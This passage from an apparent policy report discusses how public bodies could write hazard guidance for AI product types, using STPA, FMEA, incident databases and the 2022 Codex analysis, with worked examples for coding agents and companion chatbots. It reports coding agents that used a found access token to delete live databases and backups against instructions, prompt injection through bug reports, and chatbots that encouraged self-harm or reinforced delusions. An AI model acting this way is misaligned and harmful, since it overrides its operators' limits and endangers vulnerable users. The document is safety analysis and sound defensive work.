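
### Models, functions and permissions

One way round the problem is to write separate guidance for models and products. Pouget and Zuhdi describe a precedent in medical software, the standard IEC 62304, which requires manufacturers to assess any off-the-shelf software they put into a device and to add controls and tests if the supplier's documentation is inadequate. The maker of a companion chatbot could do the same with another developer's model, provided that developer had measured the model's common faults and published the results. This would work for all three products in the example.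 It would not help with a general assistant, because the product guidance would still need to start from a purpose.

A public body could instead write *guidance for functions* and let makers combine the parts they need. One module might cover systems that remember their users, another systems that read documents from strangers, and another systems that rank people. A general assistant would need most of the modules and a CV screener only a few. NIST intends organisations to combine its overlays in this way, and the risk profiles from Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, also let a service combine risk factors (*How developers would use hazard guidance* covers them).

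However, some hazards arise only when features are combined. Suppose an employee tells an office assistant about her depression, and months later her manager asks the same assistant to rank staff for promotion. A module on memory and a module on ranking might both fail to cover this hazard. Ten modules would form 45 possible pairs, too many for a public body to study thoroughly, but a maker could still check the pairs in its own product.

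Types could also depend on *what a system can access and do*. An engineer can usually read a system's permissions from its settings, and they don't depend on how the system is advertised. If an agent reads strangers' text, has access to private data and can send messages, someone may trick it into sending the data out, whatever its job. But judging by permissions alone would place a companion chatbot among the safest AI products, even though its conversations can harm users. The OCC avoids this mistake by suggesting that banks' systems be ranked by their potential consequences and the degree of human oversight, as well as by how much agency people give them.

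The three approaches would work best together. Guidance for a product type could start from the product's purpose, include the modules for its functions and permissions, and refer to a separate document on model faults.

For general assistants, the guidance writers could borrow a rule from the Commission's draft. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, especially if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples promote it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as effectively a presumption that such systems have high-risk purposes, and warns that it "may set a high bar" for providers who want to avoid it.

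By the same reasoning, a general assistant would belong to every type that its provider had not credibly ruled out. The provider might have to read twenty guidance documents, because a product that does twenty jobs has the hazards of all twenty.

### General requirements or standards for specific uses

The AI Act sets the same requirements for every high-risk use, and European standards bodies are writing general standards to support them. The main advantage of this approach is that a general standard applies immediately to products nobody had thought of when it was written. Writing one also takes less work than writing a separate standard for every use. According to Pouget and Zuhdi, a standard usually takes about three years to develop and often more than five to update. A committee that started now on a standard for coding agents might finish in late 2029, by which time the agents could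 be very different.

In *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, a doctoral thesis at Télécom Paris, Gornet (2025) argues that technical standards should concentrate on particular uses of AI, because trying to cover so many kinds of system at once is an obstacle to clear requirements. She analysed 436 charters of AI ethics and interviewed members of the European committee drafting the AI standards. She concludes that standards bodies avoid hard choices about values by keeping their standards general, so the standards repeat the charters' principles without telling companies precisely how to comply.

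Fairness illustrates the difficulty. Pouget and Zuhdi suggest that regulators might investigate a job evaluation system if its scores consistently differed by 20% between groups, but might set a much lower threshold for a system that controls access to medical care. A standard for all AI can't sensibly include either threshold, so it is likely to use a word like "appropriate" instead. The need for explanations also varies, since a rejected job applicant may need one, whereas an emergency doctor may have no time to read it. The European Commission has been much more exact about narrow products. For HIV tests, it specified how many experiments to run, who should carry them out and what results the test must achieve.

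Gornet's evidence supports her account of the problem better than her proposal for specific standards. A committee on CV screeners would still have to decide how large a gap between men and women is acceptable, and it too could use vague wording to avoid deciding. Specific standards might also worsen another problem she found. Large companies can send teams to the existing committee, while academics and civil society groups struggle to find the time and money to take part. If there were thirty committees, companies might be the only participants in most of them.

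Hazard guidance avoids some of this dispute because it can list discrimination against women as a hazard of CV screeners and explain how to test for it without setting an acceptable gap between women and men. General standards could still set out the risk management process and cover products that have no guidance of their own. Pouget and Zuhdi similarly recommend that standards for each domain adapt the general ones, much as type C standards do for machinery.

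### Products that change type

A single update can change a product's type. Suppose the companion chatbot gains access to users' email and bank accounts so that it can run errands. It now has the hazards of an agent as well as those of a companion, and a user who regards it as a friend may approve a payment without reading the details. Partnership on AI encourages developers to renew their governance processes after a significant update, such as one that adds video or connects a model to live databases. Hazard guidance could similarly require makers to check again which guidance applies when they give a product a memory, new permissions or a new group of users.

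Replacing the model inside a CV screener would not change the product's type, so the maker could keep most of its hazard list when it repeated its tests.

People can also change what a product is for without changing the software. For example, a manager might ask a coding agent to write a script that ranks 300 CVs. Guidance on deleted databases and stolen passwords would not protect the applicants, even if the agent's maker had followed all of it. Under the AI Act, anyone who modifies a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk may take on the duties of a provider. That could include the manager's employer, which probably would not know it had taken them on. It is less clear whether such brief use counts as modifying the purpose, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on this part of the Act.

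Gradual changes of type are harder to spot. A general assistant can become a companion to some users without anyone deciding that it should, as they begin to tell it about their day. If 1% of an assistant's 100 million users come to treat it as a friend, that is a million people, and a rule based on the product's main use would not cover them. It would be better to apply the companion guidance once the number of such users is large, even if their share is small. The provider is best placed to count them, but it would have to analyse private conversations to do so, which is also a hazard.

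## How the hazards of an AI type are found

After a public body chooses a type of AI system, such as coding agents, it has to find out what can go wrong with it. It can start from a list of known problems, ask how each part of the system might fail, examine who controls what and how that control could fail, or study past accidents. A careful analyst would combine these methods, because each tends to miss hazards that another would find.

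### Checklists and component failures

The quickest method is to work through a checklist. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) lists 24 AI hazards drawn from the literature. The idea came from the list of machinery hazards in EU law. The paper uses "hazard" to mean a root cause, such as wrongly labelled training data or *data drift*, in which the data a system meets in use gradually stops resembling its training data. It classifies each hazard by the development stage at which it arises, by whether it is technical, socio-technical or procedural, and by whether the remedy lies in the AI system or in the wider application.

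A team first removes the hazards that cannot arise at its current stage, then those that do not matter for its product, and records its reasons. Researchers simulated this process for a neural network that detects a type of power grid fault that can start wildfires, interviewing the lead data scientist and domain expert for four hours in total. They removed discrimination from the list because the network's only inputs are voltage and current. They kept data drift because a grid in a different climate can give different readings.

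The paper works through only four of the 24 hazards, and Schnitzer and colleagues call the list a first version that mainly covers neural networks. One entry, "inappropriate degree of automation", would be very useful to a team building a coding agent. But a checklist can only remind people of what its authors thought of, and no entry in this one would lead the team to ask which passwords the agent can find or whether it can delete the backups.

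In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), which dates from the 1940s, a team lists the parts of a system and asks how each could fail and what would happen next. Part of an FMEA for a coding agent might look like this:

| Part | Failure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Writes a command with the wrong folder name | The agent deletes the wrong files |
| Program that runs the commands | Times out | A change to the database stops halfway |
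| Backup program | Stops without warning | Nobody can restore lost data |

All three are real problems, and a team preoccupied with the language model might forget the last one. But FMEA is poor at finding accidents in which the parts work as intended. Suppose one password opens both the test database and the live one, the database deletes whatever an authorised user tells it to delete, and the storage company deletes a disk's backups along with the disk. Each of these designs may be reasonable on its own, but together they allow one mistaken command to destroy the live data and its backups.

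### What incident records add

For CSET, Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, studied the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of more than 1,200 incidents and near misses. A detailed review of over 200 of them produced six "mechanisms" by which AI leads to harm. An analyst can turn each one into a question about a coding agent:

| Mechanism | Question about a coding agent |
|---|---|
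| Harm by design | Could someone sell a version built to write malware? |
| Misuse | Can a user persuade an ordinary agent to write it? |
| Attack | Can a stranger's bug report give the agent orders? |
| AI failure | Can the agent delete the wrong file? |
| Failure of human oversight | Will a programmer still read the hundredth command before approving it? |
| Integration harm | If the agent works well, can the company's reviewers keep up with the code it produces? |

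Hoffmann then checked the six mechanisms against a random sample of 200 incidents. AI failure contributed to 89 of them, more than any other mechanism.

The records are also useful for judging controls. For example, a testing company used voice recognition to look for people who had sat an English test for someone else. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. The company declared a result invalid only if two members of staff agreed, and they agreed for more than half of the flagged tests. The UK government cancelled visas based on the results. This case is relevant to any proposal to use human review as a control for a coding agent.

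The database depends on journalists, so it over-represents incidents that get attention. The figure of 89 in 200 describes press coverage and may not reflect how often AI failures cause harm. Hoffmann also points out that some harms never appear as separate incidents, such as the effect of AI companions on people's relationships. Press reports can also miss failures by coding agents. If an agent deletes a company's database and the company restores it from a backup within an hour, the company has little reason to tell a reporter, although other companies could learn a lot from it.

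### Losses, hazards and control in a coding agent

Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed STPA for complex systems, where accidents often come from interactions between parts. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes its four steps: identify the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, look for unsafe control actions, and work out what could cause them.

Suppose a company lets a coding agent edit its software and run commands. STPA calls the harms to avoid *losses*. In this case, the company could lose data it needs, its service could stop, or an outsider could obtain private information. A *hazard* in STPA is a state of the system that can lead to a loss, which is closer to what ISO/IEC call a hazardous situation. Three hazards cover most of the danger:

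- H1: live data is missing or wrong.
- H2: there is no usable backup of the live data.
- H3: passwords or private data are where an outsider can read them.

H1 may do little damage if someone notices quickly and restores the data. H1 and H2 together could ruin the company.

The control structure shows who or what can give orders to whom. From the top down, it looks like this:

1. The company's managers decide which passwords exist, what each one opens and where the backups go.
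2. The programmer gives the agent a task, approves or refuses some of its commands, and can stop it.
3. The agent, which is a language model with software around it, chooses the commands.
4. A command runner checks each command against the permission settings and passes it on.
5. The database and the cloud provider carry it out.

Information flows back up the structure as results and error messages to the agent, which writes a summary for the programmer. Outside the company, the agent's maker writes its standing instructions, and another developer may have trained the model. Two weak points are already visible in this structure. The programmer knows about the live data mainly through the agent's summary, and the managers get no signal that an old password still works.

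### Four ways to run a command unsafely

The analyst now takes each order in the structure and asks how it could lead to a hazard. The order might be harmful to give, harmful not to give, badly timed, or wrong in duration. For "run a command on live data", the answers might be:

| How the action is unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs the command | It deletes a live disk instead of a test copy | H1, and H2 if the backups go too |
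| The agent does not run it | A faulty update is corrupting orders, and the agent does not undo the update | H1 |
| The timing or order is wrong | It changes the customer records before the backup has finished | H2 |
| The command stops too soon or runs too long | It converts half the prices from pounds to pence and then reaches its time limit | H1 |

The second row is easy to overlook, because people tend to think of a safe agent as one that does less.

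The last step is to find causes. An agent might delete a live disk for any of these reasons:

- It found a password in a file that did not say what the password opens.
- The cloud provider's messages do not show whether a disk is live.
- Training rewarded the model for finishing tasks, so it works around errors instead of stopping.
- The rule against deleting live data is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, and no other software enforces it.
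- An attacker hid the command in a bug report.
- The programmer had approved 60 harmless commands that morning and did not read the next one.

From these causes the analyst writes safety requirements, each with a test:

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| Live passwords do not work from the machine where the agent runs | Leave one in the code and try to use it from that machine |
| Software outside the model blocks any deletion of live data until a person types the name of what will go | Order the deletion of a dummy disk and check that it survives |
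| Backups are in an account that the agent cannot reach | Try to delete one with the agent's permissions, then restore it |
| A change to live data either finishes or has no effect | Cut the connection halfway through |
| The agent stops and asks when a password fails | Make a password fail in 1,000 simulated tasks and count how often the agent looks for another |

The last requirement is the only one that depends on how the model behaves, so it should not be the only protection. Even if the agent stopped in all 1,000 tests, its true failure rate in such tasks could be about 0.3%, because an agent with that failure rate would have a 5% chance of passing all 1,000.

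### Two deletions of live data

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the details come from the startup's founder, Jer Crane.

The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. According to Gizmochina, it searched the code without asking for help, found an access token in a separate file and used it to delete a storage volume. SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds* describes the token as broadly scoped, so it allowed far more than the task needed. The cloud provider let the same call wipe the backups, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes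 Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

The STPA example covers this sequence well: a stray credential, an agent that works around an error, a rule that no software enforces, and backups that the agent can reach. Any one of the first three requirements in the table would probably have saved the backups or the whole database. But the example includes no requirements for the cloud provider, which could, for instance, keep deleted disks for a week so that customers can recover them. The maker of a coding agent cannot require this, but guidance could advise customers to choose a provider that keeps deleted disks.

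In July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system. Fortune (2025) reported the loss of data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent could evidently still change the database during the freeze, which suggests another requirement, that a freeze should remove the agent's write access.

The worked example was easier to write after these accidents, so its match with them does not prove that an analyst would have predicted them. The match is better evidence that the hazard belongs to the type, since two agents from different companies destroyed live data that they had orders to leave alone. The entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), would be much less useful for finding causes, because its AI-generated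 summary attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task and does not mention the token.

### OpenAI's analysis of Codex in 2022

OpenAI published a hazard analysis for code-writing models before coding agents were common. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) studied Codex, a model that suggested code to programmers through tools such as GitHub Copilot.

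The hazard analysis of Codex began with tests of the model's abilities, because an analyst cannot judge how a system might fail without knowing what it can do. Codex could usually keep track of two or three related variables but struggled with four or more. It did best on problems that fitted into one function or module, and did badly on programs that do several things at once.

The team then looked for hazards from six sources:

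- applications of the model;
- alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what the user intends;
- the design of the system;
- law and regulation;
- defence and security;
- economic and environmental effects.

They defined four kinds of loss: direct harm, incitement or manipulation, discrimination, and errors with serious consequences. The usual severity scales did not cover all of these, so they wrote their own, here slightly shortened:

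| Severity | Examples |
|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability, loss of the system |
| 2. Critical | Manipulation or discrimination that may put several people in hospital; serious errors that affect many people |
| 3. Major | Injury or serious error that affects a few people |
| 4. Minor | Injury or error with no long-term harm |

A letter gives the probability, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The team rated the hazard that Codex would respond to buggy code with more bugs as 2B, which means "stop operations and rectify immediately". They expected controls such as code-scanning tools to lower the rating to 2C, where senior managers decide whether to accept the risk.

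The scale is hard to apply to an accident like the one at PocketOS. A deleted database could count as a "system loss", which is on the same level as a death, or as a serious error that affects many people, which is one level lower. Guidance for coding agents would need its own examples for each level.

Much of the list still applies in 2026. Agents can still write insecure code, or code that looks right but does something else, and copied code can cause legal trouble. Khlaaf and colleagues also worried about programmers "falling asleep at the wheel" and accepting bad suggestions. This is probably a bigger hazard now, because an agent can produce more code in an hour than a programmer can read in a day.

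Other entries are out of date. The team rated the use of Codex to build weapons or aerospace systems as 1E, catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could manage only narrow, tightly specified tasks. That reason no longer holds, since the coding agents of 2026 work across whole codebases. The team helpfully wrote the reason beside the rating, so a later reader can see that the risk needs to be reassessed. Hazard guidance could record the reason for every rating that depends on what a model cannot do.

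The Codex analysis could not cover the hazards of an agent that acts, because Codex returned text and a person decided what to do with it. It has no entry for deleting live data, using a password found in a file, or following instructions hidden in a bug report. Some of its controls suit only a system that makes suggestions. For example, the team described limiting how often people could use the model as a primary tool until it understood the hazards better. Such a limit would give little protection against an agent like the one at PocketOS, which deleted everything in a single call.

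### Hardware methods and the problem of interactions

Khlaaf, who was lead author on the Codex analysis, later criticised it in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). The paper argued that the six hazard sources were too general for finding hazards systematically, and that AI researchers were borrowing the wrong methods from engineering.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) was developed for hardware, where parts fail at random and engineers can measure how often. Software fails systematically, meaning that a fault causes the same failure whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. Machine-learning models are harder still to analyse, because studying a model's design does not reveal what it has learned.

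Khlaaf is right about failure rates, which are harder to apply to AI agents than to mechanical parts. If a valve sticks once in 1,000 uses, two independent valves in a row will both stick about once in a million. An agent that breaks a rule in one test out of 1,000 may do so every time a password fails, and the tests may have included only one such task. A customer whose passwords often fail would then have far more trouble than the test suggests. Adding a second copy of the model to check the first might not help either, since both could make the same mistake.

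The objection is weaker if a team uses FMEA's questions without the numbers, because asking how a backup program could fail is worthwhile even if nobody can say how often it will. The objection does not apply to STPA, which does not need failure rates and which Khlaaf recommends for studying how the parts of a system interact.

Khlaaf also objects to bare lists of possible harms because they do not show how a harm would arise in a particular system, how likely it is or how to look for it. Lists are also criticised for missing interactions, though whether they do depends largely on how the entries are written. "Excessive permissions" leaves out the interaction that did the damage at PocketOS, while "The agent finds a live password in the code, and the same password can delete the backups" includes it. A public body could produce entries like the second by analysing a generic agent, much as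 researchers did for the infusion pump, and publishing the results. Makers and customers would still have to look for interactions with software that only one customer has.

Khlaaf proposes describing the conditions in which a system is meant to work before assessing its risks. Makers of self-driving cars already do this, since a car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. For a coding agent, the description could cover whether it works with live data and whether its users can read code. Khlaaf also wants a separate assessment for each use of a general-purpose model.

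### Adapting STPA and probabilistic risk assessment to AI

Rismani and colleagues tested whether STPA works for AI by applying it to three systems:

- a model in the Netherlands that warns doctors of blood infections in premature babies;
- a system in Canada that learns how much insulin to give people with diabetes;
- image generators that artists use for storyboards.

The researchers turned what they learned into a guideline called PHASE, which keeps STPA's four steps with some changes. The losses it covers include privacy and creativity as well as injury. Its control structure allows for parts of the system to change roles. For example, the infection warning is only advice if doctors may ignore it, but it controls the doctors if the hospital requires them to act on it. The researchers also added a type of cause that STPA does not usually consider, in which a system's abilities change and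 its safeguards do not keep up. This can happen when a coding agent receives a new model overnight.

A model that warns doctors of infections in babies might pass an accuracy test, but a baby could still die because a doctor misunderstood the alert. An analyst who studied only the model would miss this hazard, but one who considers the doctor and the model together can find it.

This work takes time. For the insulin system, the lead author met two researchers monthly for eight months. The results also depend on the analyst, who can leave the awkward parts out of the diagram. Rismani and colleagues suggest that several analysts work separately and compare their lists. None of the three systems they studied was an agent that chooses its own commands, so PHASE still needs to be tested on one.

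Nuclear and aerospace engineers use *probabilistic risk assessment* to trace sequences of events that could end in disaster and estimate how likely each one is. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of this method to general-purpose AI. The analyst goes through a system's capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, what it has the means to do, and the parts of society it could affect. The analyst then imagines each one at its maximum, with everything else unchanged, and asks what new harms could follow. For example, the analyst might imagine that a coding agent had every password in the company but was no more intelligent than before.

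The analyst considers harm from a system's competence as well as from its mistakes. An agent may delete a database because it misunderstood a task, or because it was very good at getting past obstacles. Both seem to have contributed to the harm at PocketOS.

Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands for likelihood and severity, such as orders of magnitude, because new kinds of accident have no history from which to calculate a rate. They chose breadth over depth, which suits a general assistant with hundreds of uses. STPA seems more useful for a coding agent, since it leads to requirements that an engineer can build and test. The bands are also still judgements. If nobody has seen an event happen, calling it a one-in-10,000 risk may make a guess look like a measurement.

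### Language models as analysts

STPA is slow and needs expertise, so researchers have tried giving some of the work to language models. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. The model suggested groups the app might affect, including local businesses, and what each could lose. They ended up with 20 groups, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, and merged the hazards into 50 with the model's help. Finding hazards for all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.

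One of the 50 hazards listed was that the app might send people to ecologically sensitive areas or onto trails in dangerous conditions. The researchers say they would not have thought of some of the hazards without a systematic search. But the list also includes the lack of a central dashboard for monitoring performance, which is a missing control. When the researchers checked their plan for a dashboard, they found nothing to ensure that anyone would look at it.

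The count of 1,159 hazards is therefore a poor measure of how good the analysis was. People still had to decide which hazards mattered, and the researchers designed controls for only three of the 50. Their position paper gives one example and does not compare the model's list with one from an experienced team.

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, studied how such tools go wrong. A language model may cite a safety standard that does not exist, or write a requirement too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". Their tool therefore uses ordinary software to structure the analysis. For every control action, the software creates an entry for each of the four ways the action could be unsafe. The model must complete each entry or explain why it does not apply, so any omission is visible.

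The tool was run with five models on an automatic braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. The most thorough model, Claude Sonnet 4, found an average of 183 unsafe control actions per system, about four times as many as GPT-4o, which found 45. The method and instructions were the same, so the difference came from the choice of model.

The researchers also had the tool analyse its own design and searched the results for eight safeguards that such a tool should have, such as keeping a record of every request. The results from a pair of strong models included all eight, while those from a weaker pair included three. In a separate test with 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis, detailed rules raised the share of requests that the tool handled fully safely from 10% to 80%. General advice to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference.

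These tests measure whether a model follows good practice and mentions the right subjects, but not whether it finds the hazards that matter. The search for safeguards relied on keywords and produced some odd results. The weaker pair mentioned six of the eight safeguards when it had no rules, but only three when it had the full set. Tetteh and colleagues also report that an earlier, more favorable result disappeared when they repeated the experiment under stricter conditions.

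### Counting the hazards that an analysis missed

Few studies have measured how the methods compare. The range from 45 to 183 compares models rather than methods or human teams, and there is no reference list of real hazards to check the results against. The longer lists may therefore contain more real hazards, or they may divide the same ones more finely. Rismani and colleagues compared FMEA with STPA for image generators and found STPA more structured and better at revealing hazards that come from a system's surroundings. They judged the quality of each method but did not establish what share of the hazards it found.

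A public body could estimate how much it had missed by using two teams. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one team finds 40 hazards of coding agents, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so it may have found about half of all the hazards there are. That would put the total at 60:

*N* = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

Together the teams have found 50, so about ten remain. Ecologists count fish in a lake in much the same way.

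The estimate is likely to be too low, because both teams will find the obvious hazards and may both miss the obscure ones. This underestimate could be worse with two language models that learned from similar texts than with two teams of people with different backgrounds. Someone also has to decide when two entries describe the same hazard. Tetteh and colleagues found that matching entries by their words gave agreement rates 43 to 61 percentage points lower than matching them by meaning. If the public body recognised only ten of the 20 shared hazards as matches, its estimate of the total would double to 120.

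It could also save a list and compare it with later accidents. The entries that OpenAI published in 2022 would have failed this test when an agent deleted live data at PocketOS, since none of them covered that hazard. The test finds only missing hazards that have already hurt someone and been reported in the news, but it doesn't require agreement about how many hazards exist.

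## What guidance for companion chatbots would contain

Once analysts have identified the hazards of a type of AI system, someone has to turn them into a document developers can use. For companion chatbots, the document would cover scope, expected users and uses, foreseeable misuse, hazards, controls, tests, residual risks, monitoring and conditions for revision. The example below is illustrative. Apart from the legal requirements it mentions, no source prescribes its entries, numbers or pass criteria.

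### Scope and borderline products

The guidance could borrow its definition from SB 243, California's 2025 companion chatbot law. That law covers AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for instance by keeping up a relationship over several conversations. The definition depends on what a product can do, not on how it is advertised. *Adam's Law*, by the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026), concludes that it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots as well.

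Some products would still be hard to place, so the guidance would give examples:

| Product | In scope? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An app that offers a virtual friend or partner | Yes | This is the central case |
| A general assistant that remembers its users | Yes, once thousands of people treat it as a friend | The hazards don't depend on what the other users do |
| An "AI therapist" that FDA regulates | Yes, in addition to FDA's rules | Users have much the same conversations with it |
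| A character in a video game | Only if it can discuss subjects such as self-harm or sex | A character that talks only about the game poses little risk |
| A shop's customer service chatbot | No | Customers rarely form a relationship with it |

General assistants belong in the table because so many people use them. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed heightened emotional attachment to it, according to *OpenAI enhances ChatGPT's responses to mental health concerns*. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports more than a billion weekly users. If the share has not changed, about 1.5 million people a week show such attachment to a product that OpenAI does not sell as a companion.

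### Expected users, uses and misuse

The guidance would describe the people who actually use companion chatbots, even though a provider might describe its intended users as adults who want light conversation. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) cites a survey in which 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion. Other expected users include people who are lonely, grieving or under stress, and adults who want romantic roleplay.

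This part would also record the benefits, since a control that drives people away from a chatbot also deprives them of its benefits. Users value a companion that is always available and does not judge them. The Future of Privacy Forum mentions a Stanford study in which 3% of young adults who used a companion chatbot said it had temporarily halted their suicidal thoughts. This figure reflects what the users believed, and nobody can know what they would have done without the chatbot.

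Foreseeable misuse would include at least these cases:

- A 14-year-old enters a false date of birth.
- A user asks about suicide methods and says it is for a story.
- A user with depression treats the chatbot as a therapist and cancels the real one.
- A user gives a character a pretend weapon to see what it will do.

*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that the last case was a popular challenge among users of the companion app Replika.

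### What Replika users posted

Zhang and colleagues produced the most useful starting list of hazards for this type. They collected 35,390 conversation excerpts that 10,149 users had posted on Reddit between 2017 and 2023, mostly as screenshots. Two researchers coded 2,000 of them by hand, and GPT-4o coded the rest. The result was 10,371 excerpts with harmful behaviour by the chatbot, in six categories:

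| Category | Share of harmful excerpts |
|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% |
| Relational transgression, such as manipulation or ignoring the user's feelings | 25.9% |
| False or misleading information | 18.7% |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% |
| Encouraging substance abuse or self-harm | 7.4% |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% |

General taxonomies of AI harm would have missed much of this. The researchers started with categories from such taxonomies but had to rebuild their list, because those categories didn't include behaviour such as manipulation or infidelity. They also recorded whether the user or the chatbot started the harmful behaviour. This helps a developer choose a control, since a filter on users' requests can't stop a chatbot from making unprompted sexual advances.

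The percentages do not measure how often Replika behaved badly, because people tend to post the conversations that shock or amuse them. GPT-4o may also have overcounted harm, since the human coders found it in 454 of their 2,000 excerpts (23%), compared with 29% for the whole collection. The data end in March 2023, so they describe much weaker models than those of 2026. The study is good evidence of what can go wrong, but the guidance would need newer sources to show which of these problems still occur.

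### Failure to respond to a suicidal user

The first full entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The chatbot misses signs that a user is suicidal, or notices them and carries on with the conversation |
| Hazardous situation | A user hints at suicide after hundreds of messages, or through a fictional character, and has told nobody else |
| Harm | Self-harm or death |
| People most exposed | Teenagers, isolated adults and people who confide only in the chatbot |
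| Strength of evidence | Strong that chatbots sometimes fail in this way, weak on how many deaths this contributes to |
| Controls | A separate detector that reads the whole conversation; a rule that ends any roleplay when it is triggered; one-tap access to a crisis line; trained staff who review the most serious cases |
| Test and pass criterion | Run 3,000 simulated conversations that clinicians helped to write, with equal numbers of plain statements, late hints and roleplay. No reply encourages suicide or describes a method, and at least 95% of conversations in each group lead to an offer of human help |
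| Side effects of controls | False alarms, less privacy, and users who stop confiding in anyone |

The need is large. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many people are suicidal in any week and some of them will talk to a chatbot about it, so the estimate does not mean that ChatGPT made them suicidal. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her parents, best friend or therapist. She later died. A chatbot may be the only one able to suggest that such a person speak to someone.

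Zhang and colleagues found 304 excerpts in which Replika encouraged self-harm or failed to take it seriously. When it asked one user about a treat for the next day, the user answered "die", and Replika advised enjoying the moment. In August 2026, the independent evaluator Transluce published a test of 77 versions of AI models in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in crisis. Newer models responded much better than older ones to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled with creative writing and roleplay about suicide. Many companion apps sell roleplay, so a developer can't assume that a model's good score on obvious crises will carry over to its product.

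Long conversations are another weak point. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI said that it was working to keep its safeguards reliable in long conversations, and that its filters had let some content through because they underestimated how serious it was. The illustrative test therefore puts some of the hints late in the conversation.

A perfect score on 3,000 conversations would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.1%. The 95% criterion is harder to interpret, because scores depend on how difficult the conversations are. After an update in 2025, OpenAI's model followed the company's rules in 91% of test conversations about suicide, up from 77% (The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*). But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its new mental health tests around cases its models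 were getting wrong, so the scores don't represent ordinary use. A rival with a worse chatbot could score 99% on easier conversations. A pass criterion is only useful if every chatbot takes the same test, and the public body would have to keep some of the conversations secret so that developers could not train on them.

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the people it flags, because most users are not suicidal. Suppose a service has a million weekly users, 0.15% of them (1,500) are planning suicide, and the detector catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 1,425 people correctly and 9,985 wrongly, so only one flag in eight would be right. Showing a crisis line to all 11,410 has little downside. Telling their parents or the police would be more serious, so the guidance would reserve that for cases that a trained person has checked. Those checks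 require staff, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny team at OpenAI could not keep up with the disturbing conversations it had to read.

Developers also have to test whether an alert reaches anyone. In October 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that the alerts OpenAI had promised parents had not worked. OpenAI also lets users name a trusted person for ChatGPT to contact in a crisis, but someone in crisis might struggle to set this up, according to *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* (Chatterjee, 2026).

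### Reinforcement of delusions

If a man came to believe that his neighbours were sending him messages through their bins, a friend would probably look doubtful. A chatbot that agrees too readily may ask what the messages say, then bring them up again the next day because it remembers the conversation. He becomes surer, what he writes to the chatbot becomes more extreme, and so do its replies. Researchers in Britain have called this an "echo chamber of one", according to *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for California's legislators.

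Chatbots could plausibly contribute to psychosis or mania, but the evidence is weaker than for the other hazards. One psychiatrist in San Francisco had treated 15 patients with psychosis linked to chatbots. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which was about 560,000 people at the time. Neither figure shows that a chatbot caused the illness. Some people in any large population are psychotic or manic, and mania can make people talk far more than usual, including to chatbots.

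The best experimental evidence is indirect. The committee's analysis describes a 2026 study in *Science* in which AI systems endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. A single conversation with an overly agreeable AI left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up after a quarrel. If one conversation can affect ordinary people this way, it seems reasonable to worry about what months of agreement do to someone who is losing touch with reality, although the experiment was about quarrels and did not measure psychosis.

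| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The chatbot agrees with a user's false beliefs and adds to them |
| Hazardous situation | A user who is becoming delusional talks to it for hours and sees few other people |
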